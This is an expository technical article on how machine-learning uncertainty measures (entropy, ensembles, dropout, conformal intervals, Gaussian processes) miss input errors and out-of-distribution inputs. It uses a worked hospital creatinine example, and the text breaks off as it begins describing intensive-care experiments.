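# Input uncertainty and predictive uncertainty in machine-learning models

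## Doubt about the answer and doubt about the input

A predictive machine-learning model is a function that people fit to past cases and apply to new ones. It takes recorded quantities called features, such as laboratory values or the pixels of an image, and returns a prediction. Many models return a probability for every possible answer, and the more evenly those probabilities are spread, the more uncertain the answer is. But the model calculates these probabilities from the features as recorded. If a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, or if the new case resembles nothing in the past data, the model can give an answer a probability just as high as it would for a correct and familiar input. Doubt about the answer, given the input, is therefore different from doubt about the input itself, and the two require different methods to measure.

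An invented hospital model shows the difference. Suppose a hospital predicts whether a patient will die during the stay from one blood test, for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In healthy adults it lies around 1 milligram per decilitre (mg/dL). The model is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum called the log-odds and converts it into a probability:

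log-odds of death = −3 + 0.9 × creatinine in mg/dL

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A creatinine of 1.0 gives log-odds of −2.1 and a risk of 11%. The risk is 23% at 2.0 and 65% at 4.0. The hospital estimated the model's parameters, −3 and 0.9, from its past records (the training data).

Suppose a patient has a recorded creatinine of 2.0. A doctor might ask how likely the patient is to die given that value, whether the value is correct, and whether the training data contained similar patients. The formula estimates only the probability of death. Its output would still be 23% if the laboratory reported that its analyser was faulty that morning, or if no past patient had had a value near 2.0.

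### Three distributions

The model supplies p(y | x, D), the probability of each outcome y given the features x and the training data D. Predictive uncertainty is how spread out this distribution is. A common measure is predictive entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With two outcomes and logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1 bit, and the patient with a creatinine of 2.0 has an entropy of 0.78 bits. Everything to the right of the vertical bar is treated as given, including x. Most of the field works on this distribution. For example, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a draft textbook (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), concentrates on uncertainty in a model's output and mentions only in passing that inputs can also be uncertain.

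Input uncertainty covers two things. One is measurement uncertainty, which is doubt about the true value of a feature whose recorded value may be wrong. It is expressed as the distribution p(true x | recorded x). Computing this distribution requires knowing how far the instrument tends to err and how common different true values are. *DnNP* (2026), a paper on prediction from noisy sensor readings, gives the solution when the errors and the true values both follow a bell curve. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the recorded value and the population average, with weights equal to the inverse of the error variance and the inverse of the population variance, respectively. Suppose that true creatinine on the ward averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the test errs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The recorded value gets four times the weight of the ward average,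 so a reading of 2.0 points to a true value of about 1.8, give or take 0.27. If the hospital's formula holds for true creatinine, that range corresponds to risks between 17% and 24%. *DnNP* also shows that, in a numerical forecast, the variance of the outcome is the ordinary noise plus the variance of the prediction across the true inputs that could have produced the reading. A model that treats the reading as exact and uses a fixed allowance for noise leaves out the second term.

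The other kind of input uncertainty is about how plausible the input is under p(x | D), the distribution of features in the training data. An input from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution. A combination of values can also make an input implausible. For example, a creatinine of 4.0 with a normal urea (another substance that the kidneys clear) is odd, even if each value is common on its own.

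An input can be correct and still lie far from the data the model was fitted to, or be wrong and look typical. Suppose creatinine values in the hospital's records run from 0.5 to 4.0, and a patient on long-term dialysis arrives with a correctly measured value of 12. The model gives a risk of 99.96%, extrapolated from patients whose values never exceeded 4.0. Now suppose a nurse swaps two tubes, and a patient whose creatinine is really 4.0 is recorded as having 1.0. That value looks normal, but the model gives a risk of 11% when it should give 65%. Repeating the blood test would reveal the swap. For the dialysis patient, a repeat test would return 12 again, and the hospital would need records of other dialysis patients to learn the real risk.

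Probability theory connects the model's distribution with the distribution of inputs in a single identity, on which Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, build a case that predictive uncertainty alone is incomplete:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

The factor p(x | D) describes how common such features were and carries no information about outcomes. The factor p(y | x, D) describes how outcomes depend on features, and it gives an answer for any x, however strange. A logistic regression or an ordinary neural-network classifier estimates only p(y | x, D). The factor p(x | D) can be estimated separately, without reference to the downstream model, which receives the features and makes the prediction that people act on. Neither factor contains the true creatinine, so measurement uncertainty needs information from outside the identity, such as the laboratory's error rate or a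 second sample.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into two parts. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) to variation in outcomes among identical inputs. The hospital's model predicts that about 23 of a hundred patients with a creatinine of 2.0 will die, but the creatinine value doesn't show which ones. Researchers attribute epistemic uncertainty to limited knowledge of the right model. The 0.9 in the formula came from a finite set of records, and another year's records might have given 0.7 or 1.1. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) cite the example of a weather forecaster who can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but have too little data to trust that estimate. They describe the epistemic part as reducible and the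 aleatoric part as irreducible.

Methods that separate the two consider many settings of the parameters, written θ, and weight each by how well the training data support it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Disagreement among the settings is epistemic, and the spread within each setting is aleatoric. Both are parts of the uncertainty in p(y | x, D), so both are conditional on the input. Valdenegro-Toro adds that epistemic uncertainty should rise where training examples are sparse, which would tie it to p(x | D). However, this is an expectation about how models behave and does not follow from the definition.

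### The name "data uncertainty"

The common phrase "data uncertainty" blurs these distinctions. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, use it for aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of p(y | x). One of their examples is a city's temperature, which longitude and latitude alone cannot determine. Lazic and Williams (2021), in *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models*, use it for measurement error, wrong categories, values beyond an instrument's range and missing entries. They count these defects among the main sources of uncertainty and say that modellers almost universally ignore them, in effect treating the measured value as the true one. Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, use it for poor fit with the training data, which they expressly distinguish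 from measurement noise.

Other authors merge two of the meanings under one definition. Valdenegro-Toro equates data uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, defines it as uncertainty that more information during training cannot reduce, and lists sensor noise as the first example. The textbook uses the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings keep differing however often someone repeats the measurement. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, also use "input uncertainty" as another name for the aleatoric part.

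Grouping both kinds of uncertainty as aleatoric is defensible for training, because more records of the same quality will not make the ruler or the blood test more precise, but it is misleading for a single patient. Averaging four blood samples with independent errors would halve the measurement error, from 0.3 to 0.15 mg/dL, but would not reduce the random differences between patients with the same creatinine. Valdenegro-Toro concedes that averaging may help under some assumptions about the errors. A doctor who sees "high aleatoric uncertainty" and takes it as irreducible might not order a second test.

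Measurement scientists keep the sources further apart. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, list five contributions to the uncertainty of a classification:

- measurement and labelling errors in the training data
- classes that the chosen features cannot tell apart
- the choice of model
- the estimates of its parameters
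- measurement error in the new input

A hospital with accurate past records can still get a faulty measurement today, and only a list of this kind has a separate category for that error.

### Whether two categories are enough

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has also drawn criticism in settings where the input is not in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for more than two quantities: how uncertain a prediction is, how far new data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model performs, and how much outcomes vary in the world. As a result, different authors use the same terms to mean different things.

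Their main example is the most popular formula for the split. The total is the entropy of p(y | x, D), the aleatoric part is the entropy of p(y | x, θ) averaged over the parameter settings, and the epistemic part is the difference. Researchers have also used "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data, for the randomness of the process that produced the training data, and for the randomness of whatever process supplies the test data. They have also used "epistemic" for the drop in entropy that unlimited data would bring and for doubt about the parameters themselves. These quantities are equal only in special cases. With a finite training set, the formula only estimates what unlimited data would reveal, and the estimate can be far off.

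The formula can underestimate how much uncertainty more data would remove. Suppose the hospital has no records for some group of patients and treats every death rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average rate is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy averaged over all possible rates is 0.72 bits, which the formula labels aleatoric. It labels the remaining 0.28 bits epistemic, or reducible. If the group's real death rate is 2%, unlimited records would bring the entropy down to 0.14 bits. Collecting data could therefore remove 0.86 bits, about three times what the formula labeled reducible.

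Instead of using the pair, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision someone has to make and the loss from a mistake. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, given one's current beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical forecast, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty as data arrive, and it depends on how the data are gathered.

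The mathematical half of this argument is hard to dispute, and the ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also finds that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. It is less clear whether practitioners should drop the pair. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that the formula's epistemic term does better than total entropy at choosing which new examples to label, although in those experiments it tends to be the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would resolve. They suggest that it tracks short-run learning about the parameters. They insist that a model's uncertainty alone does not show whether the model is reliable, and that the model has to be tested against external outcomes. Their notation leaves the input implicit, so their replacement, like the original pair, takes the input x as given.

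### Features that are missing or wrong

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), a group of statisticians in Munich, challenge that assumption in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. They argue that one can safely ignore error from choosing the wrong kind of model only if every relevant feature is available and measured without error, which is false in many applications. A common view is that a sufficiently flexible model, such as a deep neural network, makes this error safe to ignore because it can represent any relationship.

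One definition treats aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of y given x and counts everything else as epistemic. The boundary between the two then depends on which features x includes. For example, a die roll is pure chance to an observer who records nothing about the throw, but involves no chance for one who could measure every relevant physical quantity.

The hospital model works the same way. Suppose that a quarter of the patients with a creatinine of 2.0 have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that half of those die, against 14% of the rest. Overall, 23% die, which is the risk the model reports. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), here 0.177. If the hospital recorded sepsis, the average variance would fall to 0.153, so part of the uncertainty that looked irreducible came from the missing sepsis data. The variance would fall to 0.12 for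 patients without sepsis but rise to 0.25 for those with it. Gruber and colleagues prove that leaving out a feature can make a model overstate aleatoric uncertainty for some cases and understate it for others.

Kartashev and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They took a standard set of small images, each consisting of 3,072 numbers, and kept only 50 of those numbers, chosen at random. The accuracy of a plain neural network fell from 58% to 48%, although the objects in the pictures were no more random than before.

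A check on the input can also miss an unusual value of a feature that the model omits. If every past patient was an adult and the hospital's model does not include age, a six-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0 looks ordinary under p(x | D), even though that value is high for a child.

For features with measurement error, Gruber and colleagues derive a similar split. The variance of the outcome given the recorded value equals the average variance given the true value, plus the variance of the expected outcome across the true values that the recorded one might represent. Routine measurement error is therefore included in the aleatoric part, where it looks like chance. A model can account in this way only for error that was typical when the hospital collected its training data. If the analyser was less accurate than usual this morning, p(y | x, D) does not change.

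## How predictive uncertainty is computed and why it can stay low

The common measures of predictive uncertainty differ in how many models they use and how they reduce the outputs to one number. Most are computed without comparing the new input to the training inputs, so they can all stay low even when the input is badly wrong.

### From one model to several

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any outcome, and its uncertainty is the remainder. The hospital's model gives a patient with a creatinine of 2.0 a 23% risk of death and a 77% chance of survival, so its confidence is 77% and its uncertainty is 23%. This measure takes the features, the form of the model and the fitted parameters as given.

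Predictive entropy takes the same things as given but uses the probabilities of all the outcomes. With two outcomes, it ranks patients in the same order as the highest probability does, but with three or more, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.04 nats, although the highest probability is 50% in both cases. The maximum entropy for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

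A single model's probabilities don't show how much they would change if the parameters were different. For that, researchers compare several models. Suppose the hospital has five, all with the same intercept of −3 but with coefficients of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. For M equally weighted models, the popular formula for the aleatoric and epistemic parts becomes:

mutual information = H((1/M) Σ p_m) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

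Here H is entropy and p_m is the distribution from model m. The second term, the expected entropy, is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information is how much the patient's outcome would reveal, on average, about which model is right. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities.

For a creatinine of 4.0, the five models give risks of 45%, 55%, 65%, 73% and 80%. The average risk, 64%, has an entropy of 0.656 nats. The entropies of the five separate predictions average 0.621 nats, and the difference, 0.035 nats, is the mutual information. This is small for risks that differ by up to 35 percentage points, because each model's prediction is far from certain. Some researchers instead use class variance, which is the variance of each outcome's probability across the models, averaged over the outcomes.

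Both measures assume that the M models represent the plausible ones. Weighting every possible parameter setting by its support in the data takes too much computation for a large neural network, so practitioners use substitutes. The most popular is the deep ensemble, in which they train the same network several times from different random starting points and with the data in a different order. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that disagreement in such an ensemble comes only from the randomness of training, because every member learns from the same data. The hospital's logistic regression would show no disagreement, because its fitting problem has a single best solution. Five runs on the same records would all return a coefficient of 0.9. To get coefficients from 0.7 to 1.1, the hospital would have to fit the models to different sets of records.

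Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step of training. Practitioners usually turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and treat each run as the output of a different model. How much the runs disagree depends partly on the share of units they chose to switch off. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, notes that neither method explicitly compares the input with the training inputs. Both can detect an unfamiliar input only if the models happen to give different outputs for it, which users have to check by experiment.

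Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the range around a new forecast. Suppose the hospital also forecasts the length of a stay, as 3 days plus 0.9 days for every mg/dL of creatinine. It takes 99 past patients not used to fit this formula and lists how many days each forecast was off. To cover 90% of new patients, it takes the 90th smallest of these errors, say 2.5 days, and reports every new forecast as a range of 2.5 days either way. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the hundred is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

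This guarantee holds even if the formula is poor, though the intervals will then be wide. But it holds only if new records arise in the same way as the old ones, including any recording mistakes. It is also an average over patients, so it can hold even when the intervals miss nearly everyone in a small group. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same method returns a set of outcomes, leaving out any whose probability is below a threshold set from the past cases.

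### A creatinine value in the wrong unit

Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose a healthy patient with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL arrives from another hospital, and the transfer software copies 88.4 into a field that should hold mg/dL. The log-odds become −3 + 0.9 × 88.4 = 76.6. The table compares this entry with the correct one and two other values.

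| Creatinine entered | Risk of death (coefficient 0.9) | Entropy, nats | Risks from the five models | Mutual information, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.9% | 0.34 | 9% to 13% | 0.001 |
| 4.0 | 65% | 0.65 | 45% to 80% | 0.035 |
| 12 | 99.96% | 0.004 | 99.6% to 99.996% | 0.001 |
| 88.4 | almost exactly 100% | below 10⁻³⁰ | all almost exactly 100% | below 10⁻²⁴ |

The patient's true risk has not changed, but the reported risk rises from 11% to near certainty and the entropy falls from 0.34 nats to almost zero. If doctors reviewed the most uncertain predictions first, they would reach this patient last.

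The five models' log-odds range from 58.9 to 94.2, but the curve that converts log-odds into a probability is flat at both ends, so all five risks round to 100% and the mutual information vanishes along with the entropy. Of the four values in the table, mutual information is highest at 4.0, where the risks are closest to even. By 12 it is back to the level of a healthy patient. Epistemic uncertainty therefore falls in this model where data are sparse, although researchers expect it to rise there.

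The conformal interval doesn't reflect the error either. The forecast stay becomes 82.6 days, and the interval, 80.1 to 85.1 days, is as narrow as for any other patient. The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, so it doesn't apply to a value in the wrong unit when past values were in the right one.

### Why neural networks saturate too

The hospital's model computes the log-odds as a linear function of its input, then converts them into a probability. A neural network can fit a curve to the data, but the best-studied kind becomes linear far from the data.

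A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a, which gives each class a score equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. The network thus divides the input space into regions, each with its own matrix V and constants a. Each region is convex, so an input that moves along a straight line cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from then on every score changes at a constant rate.

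The last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. When the gap between two scores grows steadily, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. The class whose score grows fastest therefore soon has nearly all the probability. With two classes, softmax is equivalent to the hospital's formula, so the unit error is the simplest case of this effect, with only one region.

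Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when all of an input's features grow by the same factor, the confidence in some class tends to 100% for almost every input. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, which they call a very weak condition. They add that temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all scores by a constant, cannot detect these inputs. For example, dividing the log-odds of 76.6 by 3 leaves 25.5, and the risk still rounds to 100%.

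A unit error usually affects only one feature. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let one feature grow without bound while holding the others fixed. They prove that four measures then approach fixed values: the highest class probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information. The proof first shows that the class probabilities flatten out, so that small changes in the input no longer affect them. The four measures flatten too, because they depend on the input only through these probabilities. An average over several networks flattens once every member has, so the result extends to ensembles and dropout.

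The theorem mainly requires that the networks use ReLU or another piecewise linear unit, and each network's matrix V for the outer region must have no zero entries. Every class score in every network then still depends on every feature in that region. If the class scores also all change at different rates as the feature grows, a single network ends up giving all the probability to one class.

The conditions can fail at decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model is evenly split between classes. If a boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature, that feature can grow without limit for an input near the boundary without making the model more confident. In that region, the other features still determine the prediction, and V has a zero entry. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare. They trained small networks on 500 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, a standard toy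 problem, and in one network only about 6.3% of the plotted inputs fell in a region with a zero entry.

In these experiments, confidence stayed constant across large, open-ended areas with no training data. Ulmer had already seen this behaviour with intensive-care records. Mutual information varied with the method. With dropout, it stayed low in a band that stretched from the training data far into areas without any. The band was smaller with an ordinary ensemble and almost disappeared with an anchored ensemble, whose training pushes the members to differ.

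The theorem shows that uncertainty settles rather than continuing to rise with distance, but because members can vary, it need not settle at a low level. Suppose five networks have all saturated, three predicting death and two predicting survival. The average is 60% to 40%, and the entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. All of it is mutual information. This ensemble would flag the distant input. For the level to be low, the members must also saturate on the same class, as the hospital's five models do because all their coefficients are positive. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level depends on the diversity of the members.

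The theorem also describes a limit and gives no distance at which the measures become misleading. In the hospital's model, a creatinine of 12 is enough. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, although networks do give confident answers to some images of pure noise. Categorical features, such as diagnosis codes, cannot grow without bound either. Ulmer and Cinà were also unsure whether their result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured how a GELU network extrapolates and found that its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. This makes saturation likely for GELU classifiers too, but does not prove it.

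### Putting a distribution over the parameters

An ensemble of five is a crude stand-in for the full range of plausible parameters. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, examined what happens if a bell curve over the parameters replaces the single best estimate. For two classes they prove, using a standard approximation, that the confidence far from the data stays below a limit that is itself below 100%. A bell curve over the last layer's weights alone is enough. Their approximation reads:

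confidence ≈ σ( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) )

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the log-odds, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant.

The word "fixes" in the title is too strong for the hospital's case. If the coefficient has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.14, about the spread of the five models, the formula gives a confidence of 99.99% for the entry of 88.4. When an entry is extreme enough, every plausible coefficient gives a risk of almost 0% or almost 100%, depending only on its sign, so the average risk is the probability that the coefficient is positive. For the average to fall to 90%, a tenth of the plausible coefficients would have to be negative. That requires a standard deviation of 0.7, which would mean the records hardly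 show that creatinine raises the risk at all.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), published later that year by the same three authors, acknowledges the problem and adds a random function to the network's output. The function's variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls to zero and the probabilities become equal across the classes. The predicted scores stay the same, so the network keeps its accuracy. The method works because the added variance depends directly on how far the input is from the data.

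### Models that extrapolate in other ways

Saturation comes from turning scores into probabilities, a step that a network forecasting a number doesn't have. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the range of the training data, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin. The forecasts of ensemble members with different slopes therefore move further apart as the input moves further out. Suppose five models use the same coefficients that gave almost identical risks of death to forecast length of stay, as 3 days plus 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 days for every mg/dL of creatinine. For a creatinine of 1.0, the forecasts run from 3.7 to 4.1 days. For 88.4, they run from 65 to 100 days, and a doctor who saw that range would suspect a mistake.

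Such divergence also occurs in practice. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes an ensemble that predicts how fast vertical instability grows in a fusion reactor's plasma. The spread of its members' predictions rose with the input's distance from the centre of the training data (rank correlation 0.73). The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the smallest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the largest.

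However, the predictions of members with similar slopes stay close together. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensemble members learned nearly the same function and kept making similar predictions when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. Under such shifts, ensembling improved the standard score for probabilistic forecasts by less than 3%.

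*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) helps explain why ensembles behave so differently. It proves that in two idealised settings, the training procedure determines how much an ensemble's members disagree, regardless of how much is actually known. In the first, training is so thorough that every member converges to the same best predictor, and the disagreement disappears. The second is a linear model with more features than training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples cover, so each member keeps its random starting weights in all other directions. The members' disagreement about an unfamiliar input then depends on how widely the engineers scattered those starting weights. Practical ensembles lie between the two settings. Large disagreement far from the training data is therefore a useful warning, but its size has no fixed meaning,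 and small disagreement is weak evidence that the input is familiar.

A Gaussian process treats distance explicitly. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two inputs are related. The common squared-exponential kernel, s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), makes the relation fade with distance on a length scale ℓ. The variance at a new input x is:

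variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k*

K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k* contains those between the new input and each training input, and τ² is the variance of the noise. Near the data, the second term is large, so the variance is small. Far from the data, k* goes to zero and the variance returns to s², its value before any data. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates this with 15 training points between −1 and 1. Many length scales away from them, the predictions return to the prior mean. With a length scale of 1 mg/dL, an entry of 88.4 is 84 length scales from the hospital's highest past value, so the model would return only its prior mean and variance.

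Once the kernel and the noise are fixed, this formula uses the training inputs but none of the outcomes, so the predictive uncertainty is in effect a measure of how well an input fits the training data. It still does not detect errors that produce ordinary values, such as the swapped blood tubes. It also depends on the kernel. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel extrapolates in straight lines, like linear regression. Hein and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers built from radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the bumps, every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

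A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds and gives every input in the same final group, or leaf, the same prediction. If the highest threshold in the hospital's tree were 3.2 mg/dL, patients with entries of 4.0, 12 and 88.4 would all get the same risk with the same uncertainty. A random forest, which averages many trees, also predicts constants outside the training data. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), it extrapolated worse than the three methods it was compared with. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, observe that trees often become overconfident in this way when the inputs shift. To address this, they put a Gaussian process in each leaf, which gradually takes over the prediction as an input moves away from the leaf's training points.

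The choice of model largely determines predictive uncertainty outside the range of the training data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion by comparing several methods, which gave similar uncertainty bands inside that range and visibly different ones outside it.

*JUCAL* (2026) argues that a model can reasonably have low uncertainty about an input far from its training data if the input is an unusually extreme example of one class. For example, a model that diagnoses kidney failure should be very confident about a creatinine of 12. The same value, equally far from the training data, is a poor basis for predicting death, because patients on dialysis live with it. The input alone therefore doesn't determine whether high confidence is reasonable.

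### The limit on disagreement among models

Aldomà and colleagues, whose position paper argues for modelling inputs as well as outcomes, also object that the number of models in an ensemble limits how much uncertainty it can express.

Their derivation starts from the average of M models' probabilities for an outcome. This average is at most the largest of the M probabilities, and at least the largest divided by M. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the outcomes gives:

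L ≤ predictive entropy ≤ L + log M

L is the expected value of −log max p_m(y | x), which uses, for each outcome, only the model that gives it the highest probability. Averaging the M models' predictions can therefore add at most log M to L, however strange the input is. For five models, this maximum is 1.61 nats, and it is reached when each model is certain of a different class. Each model's entropy is then zero, the average gives 20% to each of the five classes, and the mutual information is 1.61 nats. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can have similar uncertainty values.

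One test of this used five small neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The networks classified about 68% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The test set was 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% photographs of house numbers from SVHN, for which none of the ten answers can be right. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 photographs. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 photographs. It tended to rise and fall with expected entropy, so this supposedly separate measure of epistemic uncertainty added little information.

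Images with higher expected entropy still tended to have higher mutual information when the researchers swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training data. Expected entropy rose, as it should when labels become less reliable, while mutual information stayed about the same on average. Detection of unfamiliar images was even worse for CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise than for house numbers.

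The researchers also compared uncertainty scores using risk-coverage curves. They removed test images in order of each score, most uncertain first, and calculated the accuracy on the rest. With a good score, house numbers and misclassified photographs are removed first. Mutual information did worst, expected entropy and the highest class probability did better, and multiplying the model's probability by the true density of the input gave the best curve.

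This curve is an upper bound on what is possible, because it relies on the true density, which no deployed system has. House numbers and photographs of animals hardly overlap, so knowing the true density comes close to being told which images are foreign. The curve shows that this knowledge would be valuable, but a density model trained on real data may not supply it, since such models sometimes assign higher density to foreign images than to familiar ones.

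The weak networks also limit what the test can show. A classifier that gets a third of familiar photographs wrong is bound to be unsure about many of them, so their uncertainty scores overlap with those one would expect for house numbers. Results from stronger models are mixed. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) left three of the ten classes out of training and measured how well each part of the uncertainty detected them. Detection improved as the networks grew from 4 to 41 million parameters, but expected entropy often did better than mutual information. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), by contrast, a deep ensemble's mutual information was 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and was more informative than expected entropy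 for detecting them. Mutual information therefore fails to detect unfamiliar images with some ensembles and datasets, but not in general.

The log M limit is correct, but it explains less than the position paper suggests. Christensen and colleagues prove that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models (M) or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, the maximum is 0.69 nats whether there are two models or two thousand. The number of models sets the limit only when there are fewer models than classes, as with five networks and ten classes. Aldomà and colleagues note that the number of classes also limits the entropy of an exact Gaussian process, which is not a finite ensemble.

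A score that has a maximum can still be useful for detection. If familiar images had a mutual information below 0.5 nats and foreign images had values between 1.0 and 1.6, a threshold at 0.75 would separate them perfectly. The maximum only prevents the score from distinguishing between inputs that have all reached it, such as strange and very strange images. The overlap between familiar and foreign images in the CIFAR-10 experiment is an empirical finding about those networks, not a consequence of the maximum.

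The unit error is a different failure. The five hospital models have a mutual information below 10⁻²⁴ nats, far below the limit of 0.69. It is low because the models are confident and agree, not because of the limit. Aldomà and colleagues list confident agreement as a separate failure, which occurs on inputs where all the models extrapolate confidently and wrongly. Raising the limit by adding models would not help if the new models also had positive coefficients.

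Christensen and colleagues show that when a finite set of models is very confident, mutual information has to be smaller than expected entropy. Suppose four of five models give a patient no chance of survival and the fifth gives 1%. The expected entropy is 0.011 nats and the mutual information is only 0.003. Larger networks tend to be more confident, which helps explain why the epistemic share of the uncertainty shrank to about 20% in the largest networks they tested. Adding models to the ensemble relaxes this constraint, and larger ensembles did detect the left-out classes better in their experiments.

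Aldomà and colleagues discuss two objections to their proposal. The first is that p(x | D) is often too difficult to estimate. Images and text have so many dimensions that even the best generative models approximate the true distribution poorly, especially in regions with few examples, where a warning matters most. Many successful detectors avoid the problem by measuring distances between inputs inside a trained network or by using conformal methods. The authors reply that using an input model as a filter before the downstream model, or letting the two share components, can limit the computation required. They concede that more computing power would not remove the underlying difficulty.

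Their second objection is that a single joint probability doesn't show why a prediction is doubtful. Suppose one patient in 50 has a certain combination of features, and the model assigns the outcome a probability of 1. The joint probability is 0.02. It is also 0.02 if one patient in 25 has the combination and the model assigns the outcome a probability of 0.5. The first patient's record may need checking, while the second patient has an ordinary record but an uncertain prognosis. A doctor could tell these cases apart by seeing p(x | D) and p(y | x, D) separately, but not from their product alone.

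## Experiments in which unusual inputs left models confident

The saturation theorem concerns features that grow without limit, but few real errors are that extreme. Only experiments can show how often models stay confident when a record contains an ordinary error or comes from an unfamiliar kind of patient. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran such experiments on hospital data in *Trust Issues*, and most methods failed. Results from 2026 are more mixed, with some newer models becoming less confident when researchers corrupt their inputs, though not always by enough.

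### Intensive-care records

Ulmer and colleagues used two collections of American intensive-care records. MIMIC-III, from a single Boston hospital, supplied 21,139 stays, and eICU, from many hospitals, supplied 38,072. The models had to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 13% did in each collection. The researchers summarised each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate, temperature and blood pH, with six statistics over seven stretches of time, which gave 588 features.

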